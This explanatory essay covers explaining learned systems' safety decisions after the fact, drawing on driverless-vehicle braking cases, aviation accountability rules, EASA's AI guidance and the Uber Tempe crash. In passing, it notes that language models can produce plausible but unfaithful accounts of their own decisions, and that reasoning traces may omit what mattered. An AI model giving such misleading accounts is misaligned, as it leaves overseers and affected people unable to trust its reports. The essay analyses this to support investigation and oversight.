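# Explaining an AI System's Safety Decisions After the Fact, and Whether AI Must Give Reasons

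## What it means to explain a decision after the fact

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision produced after the decision was made, by a method separate from the one that made it. Pilots, ships' officers and engineers have long had to explain their decisions when safety was at stake. Today a learned system may make such decisions instead, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Researchers have developed several ways of explaining what these systems do, and lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether anyone is entitled to an explanation.

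In an invented case, a driverless van is doing 80 km/h on a dry, straight road in the early afternoon. Its lane is empty. An overhead sign casts a hard-edged shadow across the road, and a man stands on the grass verge looking at his phone. The van brakes as hard as it can, and the car behind runs into it. The car's driver, who now has a neck injury, asks why the van braked.

The question of why the van braked can mean at least four things. The driver may want to know what caused the braking. A cause in this sense is anything that, if it had been different, would have let the van drive on. The shadow could be a cause, and so could the score at which the software is set to brake, or a manager's decision two years earlier to leave out the radar that would have shown an empty road. All three can be causes at once, and which of them belongs in the explanation depends a good deal on who is asking.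 A developer wants to hear about the braking score, for example, but the injured driver probably doesn't. *Explainability*, Omeiza and Kunze's guidance on driverless vehicles, distinguishes three groups: end users such as passengers and pedestrians; developers and technicians; and a group that includes regulators, auditors, accident investigators and insurers.

The driver may really be asking whether the van was right to brake, which even a complete list of causes would not settle. Or the driver may want to know who must answer for it. *Follow the Norm* (2026), drawing on the work of Mark Bovens, treats accountability as a relationship between an actor, who owes an account of what it did and why that was acceptable, and a forum, which may question the actor and then judge it. The van is a poor candidate for the actor. In *AI and Responsibility*, the philosopher Kiener proposes that a person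 must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. A lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck alone meets both conditions, and owes the parents an answer despite having done nothing wrong. When software does the driving, Kiener finds many people who might owe an answer, including the engineers, testers, compliance staff and users.

Explaining a decision can also help prevent a recurrence, which is what accident investigators mostly care about. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), spent more than four years on complaints that Tesla cars were slowing sharply at highway speed for no visible reason. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes drops of 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The regulator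 identified no collisions. Some of the data coincided with Tesla's move in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA then closed the inquiry, but it did not rule out a defect or publish a cause for any single braking event. A problem can therefore largely go away without drivers learning why their own cars braked.

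A second inquiry, into the driverless vehicle maker Zoox, got slightly further. The company's cars had braked hard and contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), Zoox stated in its recall notice that its software "may have incorrectly anticipated a collision". This partial explanation attributes the error to a prediction but leaves out what in the scene produced the prediction, which is what an engineer would ask next.

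*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) divides explanations along similar lines: which inputs and procedures influenced the outcome, why the standards behind it are just, how to correct or review it, and which person approved it. Giving one kind of explanation does not automatically provide the others, and much confusion about explaining AI arises when someone asks for one kind and receives another.

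### Cause, reason and justification

In everyday speech, people use the word "reason" for both causes and justifications, but philosophers of action distinguish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity is his *motivating* reason, the consideration in light of which he acts. His belief in it is an *explanatory* reason, which accounts for the killing but isn't what he was thinking about. A *normative* reason would be a fact that counted in favour of the act, and Othello has none because Desdemona is innocent.

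Suppose the van's software mistook the shadow for an obstacle. That mistake explains why the van braked. The closest thing the van had to a motivating reason was "There is an obstacle ahead", but this was false, and nothing on the road counted in favour of braking.

A justification shows that a decision was right or permitted, and it can rest on facts that played no part in the decision. For example, a loose wheel that no sensor on the van picked up might have been bouncing down the embankment, a second away from the lane. Braking would then have been the best thing to do, and the company could prove it with footage from another car. Some philosophers would not count the wheel as a justification. On the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls perspectivist, a fact bears on what someone ought to do only if it falls within that person's perspective, and the wheel was outside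 the van's. Whether or not the wheel justifies the braking, the company would still have a van that brakes for shadows.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a justification, which denies that the conduct was faulty, from an excuse, which admits the fault but denies that blame follows. "There was a wheel" is an attempted justification, and "No test could have revealed this" is an excuse.

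Lawyers often keep explanation and justification closer together. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as one part of a justification. The explanation gives the main factors that led to a decision, and the rest of the justification details why the decision was right and just. This works well enough for a judge, whose written grounds are supposed to be the actual grounds of the ruling. When a learned system makes the decision, someone else may write the grounds, possibly months later, and these need to be checked against what actually led to the decision.

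Whether software can have motivating reasons is disputed. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, think it can, if the term is used loosely. For them, a system's motivating reason is whatever information played a certain role in determining its output, with no awareness required. A person who disagrees with a system's recommendation can then compare its reasons with their own and see which side missed something. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* argues that the term is too strong, because acting for a reason means taking something to count in favour of the act, and it is unclear how the internal states of an opaque model could amount to that attitude. The objection looks right about the full human sense of the word, but the looser sense is enough for much safety work. An engineer who learns that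 the van relied on the shadow has learned something useful, whether or not the van "took" the shadow to favour anything. A learned system's *reason* is therefore best understood as information the system relied on.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the company tells the injured driver that the van detected a pedestrian at the roadside who might have stepped out, and braked as a precaution. The video partly supports this explanation, since it shows the man and the phone. An insurer would probably accept it.

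Suppose also that the man had nothing to do with it, and the van would have braked even if the verge had been empty. The company's explanation is then plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, but it isn't faithful, meaning that it doesn't correctly report what caused the decision. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. "The edge between light and dark tarmac pushed the obstacle score over the limit" would be faithful, but it may sound like an evasion to the injured driver. A printout of every multiplication the computer performed would be even more faithful, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the decision.

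The company may sincerely believe its explanation, having seen the man in the video and drawn the obvious conclusion. The mistake still does as much damage as a lie, because the engineers will adjust how the vans respond to pedestrians and the whole fleet will keep braking for shadows.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers kept conflating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They worried about a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation reflects how the program reached its prediction. They also showed why asking people whether an explanation is good cannot test faithfulness. A tool could claim to highlight the words a text classifier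 relied on, but actually highlight random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the classifier and do better at their task, even though the highlights don't show how it made its decisions. People also can't spot an unfaithful explanation by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do that wouldn't have needed the explanation.

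Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation short enough to read leaves things out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that some input will always show up a gap between it and the model, and they would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given use. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility as a separate measure: whether the explanation helps someone do what they are trying to do. (Some writers on language models use "faithful" for output that sticks to the user's input, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes. That is a different property.)

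### Why the answer is hard to read off the system

If a programmer had written the van's braking rule, the code would contain a line like "if an object is in the lane and less than two seconds away, brake". That line would cause the braking, and a person could read it as a reason. Most modern learned systems are neural networks, which contain no such line for the decisions they learned to make.

A neural network is a very long calculation made of simple parts, called units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the total on. In one common design it passes on zero if the total is negative:

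output = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

Suppose a unit receives 0.9 and 0.2, its weights are 1.5 and −2, and its constant is −0.4. The total is 1.35 − 0.4 − 0.4, so it outputs 0.55. If the second input rises to 0.5, the total drops below zero and the unit outputs 0. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. In the van, the first layer receives the brightness of the camera's pixels and the last one gives a score for "obstacle ahead".

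The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and large networks have billions of them. Nobody picks their values, which start out more or less random. A training program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, uses calculus to find which way to adjust each parameter to shrink the error, adjusts them slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The final numbers give good outputs on the training examples and, with luck, on new ones. The −2 in the example above enters the calculation for every image the van processes, and its effect depends on all the other numbers around it, so it isn't specifically "about" shadows.

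Baum and colleagues see three possible obstacles here. The network may have no process that deserves to be called reasoning, its reasoning may be spread so thinly across the units that people can't get at it, or people may get at it and find it too complicated or too foreign to understand. They don't think this makes the search hopeless, since the reasons people give for their own actions are also rough approximations of something far messier in the brain. But it does mean that someone with a complete copy of the van's software is still far from having an explanation. Researchers who try to work out a network's mechanisms generally need to watch it run because, as *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out, their methods rely on the network's internal states, such as the numbers that pass between units while it processes an input, and not on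 the parameters alone.

Language models are also neural networks, but they complicate matters because they can generate explanations of their own decisions. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program around it picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. This process produces all of the model's text, including sentences that begin "I did that because". Such a sentence may draw on traces of the calculation that led to the earlier decision, but the process doesn't guarantee that it will. The same process could produce a fluent account that merely resembles the explanations people give.

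Training may favour convincing explanations over accurate ones. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that current methods favour explanations that sound right, and suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly, could conflict with making explanations faithful. Raters can tell whether an explanation is convincing, but not whether it is true of the model.

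Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, the trace comes before the answer, and the answer's tokens depend on it, so the trace can be part of what causes the decision. But it can also leave out whatever mattered most. If a language model drove the van, for example, its trace might mention the man on the verge but not the shadow.

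An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. The model writes an action, such as a command or an email, and a program carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the result and writes the next step. The transcript is the stored record of the inputs, reasoning traces, actions and results. It gives an investigator far more to read than the van's parameters do. But an action at step 200 may depend on a line the model read at step 12, and the transcript won't show which line that was.

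Any decision by a learned system then raises the questions of whether anyone can get a faithful explanation of why it happened and whether one is owed. The second question is about a duty to give reasons, which requires whoever makes a decision to explain and justify it to someone entitled to ask. That question remains open even if no faithful explanation is available. Kiener holds that answering for a harm is different from being able to explain it in detail, and that an acknowledgement or an apology is sometimes enough. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) is more demanding, arguing that decisions have to be explainable, so AI should not largely replace the people who make them, though even an opaque system may support them. The van's maker could satisfy Kiener right away by admitting its part in the crash to the injured driver, but it would still need to find out about the shadow.

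## How crews and accident investigators account for decisions

Pilots and ships' officers may break the rules when following them would lead to disaster, but they may have to account for it afterwards. For US pilots, the rule is *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). It makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and the final authority on it. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires. If the head of the Federal Aviation Administration asks, the pilot must then send a written report of the deviation.

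The regulation doesn't specify what goes in the report, but the limits on the permission suggest that the pilot needs to show that there was an emergency, that it couldn't wait, and that the deviation went no further than necessary. This is mostly a justification, so a pilot who can show all of this has a good answer even if they no longer remember exactly what made them turn left. The same duty applies to people who fly drones from the ground, under eCFR's *§ 107.21 In-flight emergency*.

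At sea, the international collision regulations determine which ship must give way. Rule 2(b), as published in the Irish Statute Book, requires sailors to consider any special circumstances that may make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. Under Rule 2(a), nothing in the rules excuses an owner, master or crew from the consequences of neglecting a precaution that ordinary seamanship requires. An officer therefore can't always justify a decision by saying they followed the rules. If any competent sailor could see that holding course meant a collision, the officer has to explain why they held course.

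When the paths of two ships cross, one normally has to give way and the other, the stand-on vessel, has to keep its course and speed. Bozzi (2024), in *With Eyes Open into the Jaws of Death*, writes that the stand-on vessel may depart from this only as a necessary and proportionate response to an immediate risk of collision, and that any other departure would be negligent. Bozzi also notes that exceptions are hard to reconcile with the aim of predictable rules. Each officer expects the other ship to do what the rules require, so an officer who does otherwise needs a good reason.

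### How investigators check a crew's account

After a serious accident, accident investigators usually ask the questions. They follow Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) maintains the annex, under which the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) notes that others, such as a court or the airline, may also investigate the same event. Their inquiries can have other aims.

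Annex 13 also bars states from releasing witness statements or cockpit voice recordings for purposes other than accident investigation, unless a designated authority decides that the benefits outweigh the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones. Without this protection, a pilot who expected to hear their own words read out in court would have a strong reason to say as little as possible, and investigators would lose information that only the pilot can give.

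Investigators need pilots' own accounts because flight recorders don't capture what a pilot believed. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as airspeed, control positions and autopilot modes, and the cockpit voice recorder stores speech and other sounds. Pilots' accounts can also be unreliable, because people misremember frightening events, and psychologists have found that people often misreport their own reasons even when calm. So investigators put the interviews and recordings on one timeline and look for places where they differ.

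On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The pilot flying told investigators he had believed the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed, would keep the aircraft from getting too slow. But the flight data recorder showed that the autothrottle was in a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed, and that the engines had been at idle for much of the final descent. The aircraft slowed to about 103 knots, when it should have been flying at 137.

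The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the aircraft was too high and that the pilot chose an autopilot mode to descend faster. But the crew had already set a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing, so the autopilot started to climb towards it. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which in that mode switched the autothrottle to HOLD. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the switch. By the time they tried to abandon the landing, the aircraft was below 100 feet and could no longer climb away.

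The pilot's account was wrong about the autothrottle, but it helped explain why an experienced crew let the speed drop for so long, which the data alone could not have done. In its report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), the NTSB blamed the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach. It also listed as contributing factors the complexity of the automation and poor descriptions of it in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. The NTSB recommended, among other things, better training on autothrottle modes.

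Crews who do almost everything right can misremember too. In January 2009, Chesley Sullenberger landed an Airbus A320 on the Hudson River after birds had disabled both engines, and everyone on board survived. He told the NTSB that he had stayed safely above the lowest speed the aircraft's systems allow a pilot to select. According to the flight data recorder, the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below that speed for the last 200 feet. The NTSB attributed the low speed partly to stress and workload, but concluded that the river had offered the best chance of survival.

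### Honest mistakes and gross negligence

Annex 13 governs the safety investigation, but it doesn't settle whether an airline may discipline a pilot or a prosecutor may charge one. Aviation addresses this through "just culture", which EU Regulation 376/2014 defines. Front-line staff should not be punished for actions, omissions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts remain punishable. This is meant to encourage people to report their mistakes without permitting recklessness.

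Telling an honest mistake from gross negligence is the hard part. The regulation does not protect "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. The psychologist James Reason popularised a simpler check, the substitution test, in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). The test is whether a similarly qualified person, in the same situation and with the same information, might well have done the same thing. If so, punishing the individual probably won't make anyone safer.

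In the Asiana case, three pilots missed the same mode change, which suggests an ordinary mistake. But their displays showed the falling airspeed, and watching it is a basic part of the job, so people can reasonably disagree about whether the crew was grossly negligent. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued that where the line between an ordinary mistake and gross negligence goes matters less than who gets to draw it, because gross negligence is a judgment that investigators can't simply read off a recording.

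### EASA's two kinds of explanation

Investigators could explain both the Asiana autothrottle's behavior and the pilot's, because engineers had designed the autothrottle's HOLD mode and its documentation described what triggered it. A machine-learning system usually has no such rule to look up, and EASA has been working out what developers should provide instead.

EASA (2024) sorts AI systems into levels by how much authority they have, and the explanation that a pilot or other end user needs depends on the level. This approach appears in the second issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, which is non-binding guidance.

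| Level | What the system does | Example | What the end user needs explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Improves what a person perceives | Better display of nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing requirements |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Adviser that recommends where to divert | Enough to use the advice in a decision |
| 2A | Carries out assigned tasks under a person's oversight | Assistant that configures the aircraft for landing | What it has decided and done |
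| 2B | Works jointly with a person and can swap tasks | Virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Enough to discuss and negotiate |
| 3A | Acts by itself, though a person can step in | Drones that one person on the ground manages | Enough to know when to override |
| 3B | Acts with no person involved | Fully autonomous flight | Nothing, because there is no end user |

In a later paper presented to aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 for systems that analyse information in the background without any link to a decision.

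EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability. *Operational explainability* is for the people using a system. A pilot may have only seconds to take in an explanation, so it has to be short, clear and on time. *Development and post-operations explainability* is for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, who want as much detail as they can get and may have months to study it.

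EASA sets ten objectives for operational explainability for the company seeking approval. The company should work out which outputs need explaining and present the explanations unambiguously. The user must be able to judge from an explanation whether the decision or action is appropriate, so the explanation might include the system's goal, the factors it weighed, the trade-offs it made, or where its data came from. Two pilots need to know if they are relying on different weather sources, and a pilot likewise needs to know if a learned system is using a different source from their own.

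The company should also decide how detailed each explanation will be and when it will appear, and let users ask for more. For example, if a system can lower the landing gear, EASA wants the crew to know before it does so, because the aircraft will handle differently. EASA accepts that when time is short, an explanation may only be useful afterwards. This is sensible, but it means pilots may have to act on advice before learning the reasons for it in the emergencies where they are most likely to break a rule.

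EASA's suggestion that training can provide "latent explainability" seems riskier. Pilots would learn how a system generally works and then interpret its behaviour for themselves during the flight. The Asiana pilot did roughly this with the autothrottle and got it wrong, even though the autothrottle followed fixed rules. A pilot's guess about a learned system could be plausible and still have nothing to do with what caused the output.

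EASA's objective that the company should ensure the "validity" of each explanation could guard against this, since validity presumably includes faithfulness. But EASA gives pages of advice on how detailed explanations should be and when to give them, and none on how to show that an explanation is valid. It also remarks that users who trust a system may accept less detail, but pilots who trust a system too much need the detail most.

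The last two operational objectives look more achievable. Crews should have procedures for when the system reports low confidence or is outside the conditions it was designed for, and they should be warned about unsafe operating conditions in time to act. Such a warning gives the pilot a reason to stop relying on the system's advice, though it doesn't explain that advice.

EASA sets nine objectives for explaining AI systems to engineers and investigators. The company should list who needs explanations and why, such as to detect bias or rule out unintended behaviour. It should document its methods for explaining the whole model or a single output. An accident investigator will often want an explanation of a single output, to find out why the system gave particular advice on a particular flight. Under the remaining objectives, the system must estimate its own confidence and monitor whether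 its inputs and outputs are within set limits. The company must also record enough data to explain the system's behaviour afterwards.

EASA calls explainability a key area of current research and acknowledges that even a carefully controlled training process may not make a neural network's inner design transparent enough. Partly because proven methods are lacking, it plans at first to keep learned components out of the most safety-critical functions.

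### The state of the rules

None of this is binding yet. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI rules (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU's AI Act. According to the drone website 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, the proposed rules cover only Levels 1 and 2 and leave out systems whose failure could be catastrophic. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that it would also bar safety-related systems from learning while in service. An investigator could then at least examine the same model that was on the flight.

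Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026, but EASA had not done so by the time of Ryan's report.

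Level 3 is further off. EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft is the first issue to explore systems whose human user is remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay by mefby, reports that the draft keeps the split between the two kinds of explanation.

### What a crew member can answer for

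EASA considers accountability unchanged for Levels 1 and 2, where the human user oversees the system and remains accountable for the operation. Companies that make these systems tend to agree. Ryan reported that Kairós Aeroespacial, which has developed a cockpit aid that helps crews compare options, told customers that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". It is less clear what explanation the accountable person could give for a decision.

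In an invented case, a cargo aircraft is over the sea at night when a fire warning comes on in the hold. One airport is 14 minutes away and another is 22. A Level 1B adviser recommends the farther one, and its display lists a longer runway and less crosswind as the reasons. The captain confirms that both claims are true and heads for the farther airport. The fire is real and burns through the control cables before the aircraft arrives.

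Months later, engineers discover that the system made its recommendation mainly because it had learned to give the extra eight minutes very little weight. Almost all the fire warnings in its training data had been false alarms. The runway and the crosswind had barely affected the recommendation, so the explanation on the display was plausible and accurate about the airports but not faithful to how the system had decided.

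The captain can say what the display showed, what they checked, how long they had, why they thought the adviser was reliable, and whether they remembered their training. That training may well have taught them to treat a fire warning as real and land as soon as possible. If it did, "the adviser recommended it" is about as weak an answer as "I followed the rules" from a ship's officer who neglected an obvious precaution. But the captain can't explain why the system discounted the eight minutes, and had no way of finding out during the flight. That explanation has to come from the company that built the adviser and the people who approved it.

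Now suppose the captain overrides the advice and heads for the nearer airport, where a gust pushes the aircraft off the runway. This time a recording shows the system recommending a longer runway with less crosswind and the captain rejecting it. In hindsight that could easily look like disregard of an obvious risk, although the fire on board was a good reason to land quickly. A captain who follows bad advice can at least point to the advice. If pilots believe that overriding a system is riskier for their careers than following it, they will probably override it less often than they should, which would make their oversight much less useful.

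The substitution test still works in both cases, provided the imagined substitute gets the same training, the same few minutes and the same display. It would be unfair to judge the captain by the explanation that engineers produced months later. Investigators therefore need to know exactly what the system displayed at the time, as well as what caused its advice. A difference between the two is itself a safety finding, because the next crew will see a similar display.

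The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots and is quoted by Halldale, wants human operators to remain the sole decision-makers, with full oversight and ultimate responsibility. It also considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or trace how they work. The two demands are connected because it is reasonable to hold pilots fully responsible for a decision if they could examine what it was based on. Otherwise, they would be blamed mostly for being closest to the system. EASA acknowledges that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

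EASA expects the transfer of authority at Level 3 to affect who is accountable, but hasn't yet settled how. Its 2026 paper for aviation authorities lists "who remains responsible" under advanced automation among the questions to ask a company seeking approval. The US drone rule offers a partial model for Level 3A, since a remote pilot who breaks a rule in an emergency already has to report it on request. But that rule assumes the pilot made the decision. If the system deviates before anyone on the ground has looked at the screen, the remote pilot can report what it did, but the reason can come only from the recorded data and the engineers.

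## Recording and reconstructing what a learned system did

To explain a learned system's decision, an investigator needs to know what the system received, what it calculated and what it did. Most of this information is lost almost immediately unless something records it. Each new camera image replaces the last, and the numbers passed between a network's units exist for a tiny fraction of a second.

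### What to store

After the hypothetical van braked for a shadow, its engineers would want to rerun the calculation. They would need the camera images, the exact version of the network (because an update can change its parameters), and settings such as the obstacle score at which the van brakes. For a language model, the input is all the text it received, including any developer instructions the user never saw and any results returned by tools.

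When a program picks a language model's tokens partly at random, the random numbers usually come from a formula that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same series, so an engineer who has the seed can repeat the picks.

Intermediate outputs, such as the obstacle score, are worth storing in case the second run gives a different result. The record should also show the software's commands and what the vehicle did, since brakes can fail. Every entry needs an accurate timestamp. At 80 km/h the van travels 11 metres in half a second. If the camera's and brakes' clocks differ by half a second, the van could seem to have braked before the shadow came into view.

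In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder to store sensor data and relevant parts of the system's internal state. The comparison with aviation is imperfect because a learned system has no documented equivalent of the Asiana autothrottle's HOLD mode. Investigators may be able to recover the system's inputs and outputs from the recorded data without learning why those inputs produced those outputs.

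### Why a replay can differ from the original

In a replay, engineers feed the stored inputs to the same version of the system and check whether it makes the same decision. Without the random seed, a language model may well make a different one. If a model gives "wait" a probability of 70% and "proceed" 30%, two separate runs will pick the same word only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The chance of an exact match also falls as the text gets longer. If each token had a 99% chance of matching the original, a 500-token replay would match completely less than 1% of the time.

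Storing the seed, or always picking the most probable token, removes the variation from random sampling, but outputs can still vary because of rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The chips that run neural networks split long sums into pieces, and how they split them can depend on how many other users' requests they are handling.

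In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured how rounding errors can change a language model's output. They gave a model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always picking the most probable token, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers made the model add numbers in the same order every time, all the texts were identical, though the model ran more slowly. Rounding errors this small rarely change what a vehicle does, but they could if its obstacle score was almost exactly at the limit.

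The system's surroundings are harder to reproduce. If a van brakes half a second later in the replay than it did originally, its cameras should show a slightly different view of the road from then on. Engineers have to simulate that view because no recording of it exists. Replaying an agent's actions poses the same problem when a web page has changed or a file no longer exists, and the replay should not resend the original emails.

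The model itself may also be gone. Companies regularly withdraw older models, and a customer who used one over the internet never had a copy. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but an outside investigator would still need Anthropic's help to run them.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Uber gave investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) the data from the whole trip and a playback of what the sensors had picked up. The investigators found that the vehicle's movements in Uber's data matched those stored by Volvo's own equipment. The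 NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains an unusually detailed public log of the self-driving system's last few seconds before the crash.

Uber's software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted where the object would go, based on the label and the object's earlier positions. But whenever the label changed, the software ignored the earlier positions. It also assumed that anything labelled "other" would stay where it was.

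| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detected Herzberg |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still | Lidar, a laser sensor, detected her as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still | New label, so no earlier positions |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | Label stayed the same, so the software used her movement |
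| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Still or along the left lane | Tracking restarted at each change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still | Tracking restarted |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No conflict predicted |
| 1.5 | Other | Still, partly in the SUV's lane | Software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Software recognised an emergency and held back braking |
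| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Alert sounded; software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator took the wheel |

The software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash, but as she walked across the road, it kept predicting that she would stay put or travel along the next lane.

Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it added this delay out of concern that false alarms could make the vehicle brake violently when it didn't need to, as the invented van did. If braking within the limits still couldn't prevent a collision after that second, the software would sound an alert and slow down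 gradually, rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

The log is detailed enough to check whether the SUV could have stopped. For a speed *v*, a maximum braking rate *a* and a maximum build-up rate *j*, the braking takes *t* = *a*/*j* seconds to reach full strength, and

stopping distance = (*vt* − *jt*³/6) + (*v* − *jt*²/2)² / 2*a*

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the SUV was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and needed about 40 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits. Based on the logged speeds, it was about 22 metres away. At 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software first labelled Herzberg as a bicycle, the SUV was about 50 metres away and needed about 42 to stop. It could therefore have stopped just in time if the software had predicted her path correctly and braked immediately.

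Uber had also switched off Volvo's own automatic braking whenever its software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk to find out what that system would have done. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed, so it probably overstates the system's performance somewhat. Uber also tested its revised software and claimed, according to Fortune (2019), that the software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The result is encouraging, but Uber revised the software after studying this crash, so it is weak evidence of how the software would perform in other situations.

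The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. An inward-facing camera showed her looking down for about a third of the time the SUV was moving, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

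The NTSB did not include the software's changing labels in its statement of probable cause, although it criticised Uber in its findings for not managing the risk they posed. An investigator with only the software's log might have given a much more technical explanation and missed the phone.

Recordings can also mislead. On the dashboard video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that people could see much farther than the video suggests. Excusing the operator based on the video alone would have been wrong.

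The log shows how the labels led to the crash, but not why the software chose them. The NTSB attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to a design that didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. That doesn't explain why the classifier, the trained part of the software that chose the labels, picked "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds and "bicycle" at 2.6. The bicycle frame, her dark coat or the angle of her body might each have affected the labels. To find out, someone would have to test the classifier itself.

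Uber could fix some of the problem without knowing why the software chose the wrong label. It changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changes. It also allowed the vehicle to brake as hard as its limits permit when it can't avoid a collision but can make it less severe.

### Modular and end-to-end systems

The Tempe log is readable because Uber's software was modular. One part detected and labelled objects, another predicted their paths, and another planned the SUV's movements. Engineers had chosen what each part passed to the next, so a person could read "bicycle, left lane" and see how it affected the predicted path and the SUV's plan.

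In an end-to-end system, a single neural network turns camera images into driving commands, and training adjusts the whole network together. Tesla described version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software this way and wrote that the network replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. Such a network may never produce a distinct label such as "bicycle", and its intermediate results are long lists of numbers whose meaning nobody chose.

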